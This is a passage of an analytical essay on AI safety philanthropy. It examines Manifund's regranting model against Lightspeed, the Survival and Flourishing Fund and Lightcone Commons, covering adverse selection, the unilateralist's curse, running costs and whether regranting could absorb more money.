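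Manifund replied that its bar for significant funding was much like other funders', and that its homepage shows what gets funded and what doesn't. Both points may be true, but neither answers the complaint. Applicants rejected by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) knew that someone with the power to fund their project had considered it, whereas applicants who hear nothing on Manifund can't tell whether several regrantors read their proposal and passed or none of them opened it. The reviewer suggested two easy changes, publishing the success rate and sending each regrantor a weekly digest of proposals that match their interests.

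The reviewer is harsher about how Manifund picks regrantors, arguing that it cares too much about a high profile. He or she criticizes the choice of Aschenbrenner, for encouraging a race to build advanced AI, and Tamay Besiroglu, for starting a company to automate the economy. Manifund disagreed about both and asked the reviewer to judge regrantors by their grants. This is fair in principle, but Besiroglu hadn't made any. Manifund also defended "the one grant" Aschenbrenner had made, although he had funded both Ethan Perez's research and Epoch. The reviewer also complained that good regrantors such as Ngo and Thomas Larsen were inactive, but each later gave away $100,000 or more in the 2025 cycle.

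### Applicants whom other funders turned down

Some people come to Manifund because another funder has rejected them, sometimes for a good reason that the funder can't publish. Linchuan Zhang, then an LTFF manager, collected anonymised cases in *Select examples of adverse selection*. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common there. Other applicants had no results to show from an earlier grant, or had faced credible accusations such as plagiarism. Several donors told one of Zhang's colleagues that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

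Zhang didn't conclude that a rejected project must be bad. In one case, another funder went ahead while Zhang was still looking into some mild concerns. As far as Zhang could tell, that funder hadn't made the same checks, but none of the concerns turned out to matter. Zhang also warned that funders who coordinate closely may all make the same mistake.

A regrantor could check a grant with the LTFF. Chen replied that this was worth doing for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller ones it took up grantmakers' time and kept the applicant waiting. Manifund had checked about two of its first 20 or so grants with the LTFF or Lightspeed. In June 2025, commenting on Nottingham's *Announcing Manival*, a post about an AI tool for assessing grant proposals, Chen still thought the losses from adverse selection were negligible compared with the gains from growing the field, though he wasn't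 very confident.

Trevor Levin, who was pointing donors to Open Philanthropy's advisory service, agreed in that discussion that it was a smaller problem than a shortage of great projects. He would worry more when the grant is big, the recipient has been around for a while, or the project is risky, and he advised donors giving six figures or more to check with professional grantmakers. Two of these overlap with Chen's warning signs. Large funders have probably never heard of a student's request for $5,000, but they probably know about an established organisation's $200,000 gap, and their decision not to fill it is useful evidence for a regrantor. It's still worth asking why they didn't, because SaferAI's lack of Open Philanthropy money was unrelated to its quality.

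### When one enthusiast is enough

Sometimes most people who look at a project think it would do harm, but it goes ahead because one of them disagrees. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Schubert (2022), an encyclopedia entry for the EA Forum, links the term to a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* raised it as a risk of spreading out funding decisions, but said the risk varies with the type of project.

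Suppose 13 regrantors, the number Manifund counts for 2025, all consider a project that would be harmful. Each is a good judge, with only a 10% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 13 turn it down is 0.9^13, or about 25%, so the project has about a 75% chance of getting money.

| Who has to approve | Chance that the harmful project gets funded |
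|---|---|
| Any one of 13 regrantors | 75% |
| Any two of 13 regrantors | 38% |
| Three members of a committee of five | 1% |

With the 34 candidates on Manifund's list for 2026, the first figure would be 97%. In practice the risk is lower, because few proposals get that many readers and regrantors can see each other's doubts in the comments. But by the same arithmetic, at least one of thirteen regrantors would probably fund an excellent project that only one expert in ten can recognise, while the committee would almost certainly reject it.

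Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm the worst projects do. In his reply to Zhang, Chen imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all gives a net gain of 600. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all gives a net loss of 1,000, and careful screening matters a great deal. Chen felt that AI safety is more like the first case. Another commenter was less sure, because an investor can lose only the investment, while a grant to someone careless with dangerous information can do damage far beyond its cost.

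Manifund's review could reduce this risk without bringing back committees. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason, so it could stop the few projects that look harmful and leave the doubtful ones to the regrantors. If it caught half of the harmful projects, the 75% in the example would fall to about 37%. But the review is mostly a legal and ethical screen, and Manifund otherwise tends to defer to the regrantor.

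The Epoch benchmark grant shows how heavily an approval can depend on Manifund's deference to its regrantors. Chen's approval note mentioned the "considerable deference" Manifund gives them, and the public proposal had too little detail for anyone else to raise a specific objection. A few months after Manifund approved the grant, Richardson wrote that work that speeds up AI makes a global catastrophe more likely, and was pessimistic about the grant partly for that reason.

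## What does the model cost to run, and could it carry more money?

Closer review would take staff time, and neither program had much to spare. Manifund runs its whole site with about two full-time staff. Lightspeed distributed nearly $10 million and then stopped, partly because Lightcone couldn't find the roughly $500,000 a year it needed to keep going.

### What Lightspeed cost

When someone later asked why Lightspeed had never returned, Habryka estimated that it had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, a good part of it his own. He drew no salary, because he donated more to Lightcone than he would have earned, but he estimated that his time was worth about $700,000 a year to the organisation.

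The total depends on how much of the eight months was Habryka's. The table assumes that everyone else cost $200,000 a year.

| Whose time it was | Staff | Evaluators | Total | Share of $9.62 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other staff's | $133,000 | $100,000 | $233,000 | 2.4% |
| Half Habryka's | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | 4.2% |
| All Habryka's | $467,000 | $100,000 | $567,000 | 5.9% |

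Habryka thought that continuing would take about $500,000 a year, or roughly 5% of what the round gave away. That estimate excludes the attention the round took from Lightcone's other projects, which he considered a major drawback, and most of the software, which Lightcone had already developed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and others. Software like this is expensive to maintain, and SFF has advertised a salary of $250,000 to $350,000 for a single engineer to work on it.

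Five percent is a modest price for evaluating 600 applications, and it would have been lower in a bigger round, because the evaluators had to read the same proposals however much money there was. The $500,000 cost would have been 10% of the total if Lightspeed had distributed only the $5 million it first announced, and 2.5% if it had distributed $20 million.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka named funding as one of the big obstacles. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only its work on LessWrong, and soon it stopped funding that too. FTX's bankruptcy estate was also suing Lightcone to recover money for creditors, and Habryka found this a bad position from which to hand out millions of dollars. He didn't explain why, but a donor might well hesitate to send grant money through an organisation that could end up owing some of its own to FTX's creditors.

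Funders can also easily leave running costs to each other, because everyone who gave through Lightspeed could use its evaluations, whoever had paid for the staff. Lightspeed's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, could give through SFF instead. Lightspeed organised 45% of the $21.29 million that SFF announced for the second half of 2023, but SFF's main round the next year came to $19.86 million without Lightspeed.

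The fast half of Lightspeed survived because it had always belonged to SFF's speculation program. By February 2025, that program had about 40 people and $20 million, an average of $500,000 per person, which was about three times the average Manifund budget that year. Each SFF round replenishes the budgets, so the program doesn't need to raise money anew every year as long as Tallinn keeps paying. SFF credits Habryka and its co-founder Andrew Critch with designing the process and software.

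Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started in 2026, charges funders 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators whose advice they follow, with discounts for the largest sums. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and it has since announced that the grants are decided. At the full rates, the platform would receive $1.35 million, well above what Lightspeed had needed, and the evaluators would receive $900,000. The real figures will be lower because of the discounts and because Lightcone waived the fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's share of about $2 million.

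The $900,000 would average $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators, three times what Lightspeed paid. Individual amounts will differ because each evaluator earns a percentage of the money given on their advice. That gives evaluators a reason to persuade funders to give more, which Lightspeed's flat fee didn't. The income is also uncertain, because funders can skip any round. A commenter on *Introducing Lightcone Commons* found it odd that an organisation so often said to be near bankruptcy should coordinate other people's giving. The fees are a sensible answer to that concern, but only if funders return for later rounds.

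### What Manifund costs

Manifund asks donors for 5% to cover running costs, which would come to $100,000 on $2 million. It has also received grants of its own, such as $90,000 from SFF in 2024. The same staff of about two run regranting and everything else on the site, so regranting has no separate cost figure. If they cost $300,000 a year together and regranting took a third of their time, the 5% would just cover it. If it took two-thirds, Manifund would need another $100,000.

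The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates how many staff several funders have for AI safety and how much each will give in 2026. Its figures are rough, but they allow a comparison:

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | $22.5 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | 1 | $11 million |
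| SFF | $64 million | 10 | $6.4 million |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

Manifund moves the least money per employee, mainly because its grants are small. But it funded 144 projects in 2025, or about 72 per employee, while Coefficient Giving's two main funds for this work list 232 grants for that year, or about three per employee. Coefficient's staff investigate what they fund, whereas Manifund's mostly check and process grants that someone else has chosen.

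The regrantors aren't on the payroll. If all 13 in the 2025 cycle put in the five hours a month that Manifund asks for, they worked 975 hours over 15 months. At the $60 an hour that Joel Becker paid Rob Long for research, their time was worth about $59,000, or 3% of the money they gave away. At $350 an hour, the equivalent of Habryka's $700,000 a year, it was worth about $341,000, or 17%.

The higher figure may be more accurate for someone like Neel Nanda, who leads a research team. Adding the 5% for operations would bring the program's cost to around 22%, far more than Lightspeed's. Lightspeed's estimate would also rise if it included the time of the people who made its venture grants. But regranting is cheap to run largely because busy people work on it without pay, and many of them would otherwise be doing AI safety work themselves.

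Manifund's donors get a lot of evaluation time for their money. Its regrantors had about one hour for every $2,000. SFF's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million and had 12 recommenders, each of whom was supposed to spend 30 hours, which is one hour for every $175,000. Even if they all spent three times as long, it would be one hour for every $58,000. Manifund's regrantors needed more time per dollar because finding a student who deserves $5,000 can easily take as long as assessing an organisation that wants $500,000.

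### The first $100,000 and the last

Manifund argues for growth on the grounds that many people would spend their first $100,000 better than a professional grantmaker spends their last $100,000. Nobody can know every field, city and circle of friends, so a professional with a large budget eventually runs out of projects they know to be excellent, while someone with a small budget only needs to know about a few.

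Suppose a professional's first $100,000 does 100 units of good and each further $100,000 does two units less. The professional already gives away $3 million. A regrantor is less skilled and knows fewer projects, so their first $100,000 does 50 units of good and their second does 30. A donor has another $1 million to place:

| What the donor does with $1 million | Good done |
|---|---|
| Gives it to the same professional | 310 |
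| Gives ten regrantors $100,000 each | 500 |
| Gives five regrantors $200,000 each | 400 |
| Hires a second professional for $200,000 and gives them the other $800,000 | 744 |

The ten regrantors do more good with the $1 million than the first professional, even though each is only half as good at the start, because the professional's 31st to 40th grants of $100,000 fall from 40 units of good to 22. If the professional's returns fell by one unit per grant instead of two, the same $1 million would do 655 units of good, and the donor should leave it with the professional. If returns fell by two units but each regrantor's first $100,000 did only 30 units of good, the ten would do 300, slightly less than the professional's 310.

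The rounds closest to Manifund's field show little sign of good grantmakers running out of good grants. Habryka found more good grants than Lightspeed could pay for. Zvi Mowshowitz felt the same about SFF's 2026 round, where he thought the opportunities were much better than in earlier years. These reports come from people who like the projects they picked, but they suggest that grant quality falls more slowly as funding grows than it does in the example.

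The case for regranting looks stronger if the professional is short of time rather than projects, as Mowshowitz also was. They may spend the last $1 million on organisations they already know because they don't have time to look for anything else, whereas ten more people could do that search.

The bottom row of the table is the least favorable to Manifund, because a second professional who is as good as the first and finds different projects beats any number of regrantors the same money could pay for. Manifund replies that foundations struggle to hire, train, manage and trust such people quickly, whereas it can give a regrantor a budget and increase it if the grants look good. That argument is plausible while AI safety funding is growing as fast as it did in 2026, but it is weaker for a donor who can already give through an experienced grantmaker with time to spare.

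The example also treats all ten regrantors as equally good. Manifund presumably invites the people it trusts most first, so the 35th regrantor is likely to be worse than the tenth, or at least riskier. Regrantors also may not search widely for grants. The five who funded Forethought, for example, weren't each spending a first $100,000 on something only they knew about.

Manifund also counts finding and training people like Becker as a benefit of the program. Becker began as a little-known regrantor in 2023 and later worked at the testing organisation METR and then at Anthropic. That benefit would be hard to value, and Becker might have got those jobs without the program.

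### What Manifund planned for 2026

Manifund's smaller plan, for $2 million, would have largely repeated the previous program. In the $5 million plan, the budgets for 15 proven regrantors and 20 newer ones add up to $4 million. The remaining $1 million was presumably for increasing the budgets of the regrantors whose grants looked best.

Manifund also proposed that regrantors employed by AI companies pay for part of their own budgets. These employees had been among its best regrantors, and they were becoming able to sell the shares that held much of their wealth. Other donors with at least $50,000 could fund their own budgets too.

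Manifund mostly handles paperwork for them, which is a valuable service. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a grants program by himself in 2021, found the process of paying people surprisingly awful, and handed it to Manifund for later rounds. Manifund also handles loans and investments, which donors can't usually make from a donor-advised fund. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used Manifund to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch and to invest $750,000 in two other organisations. Any repayment normally goes back into the donor's Manifund account, where it can fund another grant.

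Leo Gao, an AI researcher, piloted self-funding with a set of microgrants. Gao asked Austin Chen for help with the logistics, sent over a document and launched the program the same day. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* lists the terms as $10,000 per grant, mainly for alignment research, with no deadline. Gao wanted ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over and had no patience for the usual style of academic proposals. By the time of that post, Gao had made ten grants totaling $100,000.

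Self-funding removes the slowest part of Manifund's model, persuading a donor to trust someone else's judgment, but it also removes a check on the regrantor's taste. A self-funded regrantor qualifies by having money, though Manifund asks what they would like to fund and prefers people with contacts it lacks. Gao's grants would count as ordinary philanthropy if Gao had sent the cheques directly. Manifund adds the public comments, the other regrantors and the easy payments.

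### What came of the plans

Manifund had not published a total for the appeal by November 1, 2026. Donors had given $7.05 million through its site that year, but most of that was unrelated to the new program. Zhang's fund accounted for $2.77 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and regrants left over from the 2025 cycle accounted for about $840,000, according to Manifund's ledger. Some of the remaining money may have come from people who would have been regrantors anyway, but it is weak evidence of whether Manifund reached $2 million.

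Donors were certainly willing to give elsewhere. SFF's main round recommended more than twice the $28 million at the top of its estimate, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Here is how the sums compare:

| | Manifund, 2025 cycle | Manifund's larger plan | SFF main round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.98 million | $5 million | $63.13 million |
| People choosing | 13 | 35 | 12 |
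| Grants | 146 | About 370, at the same average size | 115 |
| Average grant | $13,600 | $13,600 | $549,000 |

Even the larger plan comes to about 8% of SFF's round. At its 2025 averages per regrantor and per grant, Manifund would need more than 400 regrantors and around 4,600 grants to give away as much as SFF. Regranting at its present grant size therefore can't absorb much of the money now reaching the field. Larger budgets would help, but they would make regrantors more like the program officers they were supposed to complement.

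Much more money may become available. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that another $40 billion a year in donations depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. One-thousandth of that $40 billion would be $40 million, eight times Manifund's larger target. But the total is a forecast, and safety is only one of the causes donors might choose.

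### What would run short first?

The supply of regrantors would probably limit how much more money the model could carry. Only 15 of the 34 candidates on Manifund's list have held one of its budgets before. The larger plan calls for 15 proven regrantors, so all of them would have to agree. One of them, Adam Gleave, left most of an earlier budget unspent.

Manifund also has to compete for people who are good at choosing grants. Habryka and Richard Ngo are on its list of regrantors, but they are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, where they can earn 2% of the money they direct. Offering the same share wouldn't solve Manifund's problem, because 2% of a $100,000 budget is $2,000, or about $33 an hour for someone who works 60 hours over a year. Paying an hourly rate high enough to matter to a senior researcher could easily cost more than the program's whole operating fee.

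Good small projects seem more plentiful, at least for now. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, finished a $1 million round with three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. Of 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 of those received an average of about $30,000. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million, nearly a year of regranting at the 2025 level. One reviewer's endorsement may not mean much, and the best projects presumably got their money first, but someone with relevant experience thought these were worth funding.

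SFF's history supports the same conclusion. In nine of its 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024, the total was near or above the top of SFF's own estimate, so its recommenders rarely had trouble finding uses for the money. But they can always move further down their lists, so this doesn't prove that the last grants were good.

Manifund says that good opportunities are scarce, but argues that regrantors are well placed to create new ones. The training organisation BlueDot Impact is trying to create them too. It made about $9 million in small grants in the first ten months of 2026, more than the $5.1 million that Manifund's regrantors had given in three years. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. A student who needed $5,000 in 2023 had few places to ask, but in 2026, if a regrantor declines the request, BlueDot may fund it instead.

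Reviewing the grants would be the next problem. At the 2025 average grant size, $5 million a year would fund about seven grants a week, each needing a legal check and a signed agreement. Manifund's two employees could handle this if each grant took an hour or two, but at a full day per grant, the work would occupy more than one of them all year. That estimate doesn't include closer checks for conflicts of interest or potentially harmful projects.

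Review can fail even with more staff, as SFF's 2026 round shows. The head of the company that runs SFF's process admitted that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and that some grants evaluators had recommended didn't go ahead. SFF had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later had to explain that they could advise but not veto, because earlier messages had given the wrong impression. Most of the trouble came from disagreements about what SFF should be willing to support, which more staff to check forms wouldn't have settled.

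Some people in the field worry about repeating the Future Fund's mistakes. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), a Lightcone Commons evaluator, senses a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022. Young would like somewhere to report concerns about people in the field, but worries that a reporting system might discourage people from speaking or acting freely. Chen suggested something like a court for AI safety, whose findings different organisations could use. Either would help a regrantor who doesn't know why others avoid a particular applicant, a problem that gets worse as regrantors consider applicants they don't know.

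Follow-on funding looks least likely to run short soon. If $5 million in regrants paid for 220 projects and one in ten later needed $300,000 a year, they would need $6.6 million a year in total, about a tenth of SFF's 2026 round. Coefficient Giving has also started a program for founders of new AI safety organisations, with initial funding of $200,000 to $2 million, so a project that needs more than a regrant now has an obvious place to apply.

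That could change quickly if AI companies lost much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, but that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. Another commenter thought that safety funding might matter less then, since AI progress would presumably have slowed.

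A regrantor who funds their own budget from Anthropic shares might have to stop giving just as SFF and Coefficient Giving were cutting back. Grantees would still have salaries to pay, and a researcher with six months of money would most need another funder then.
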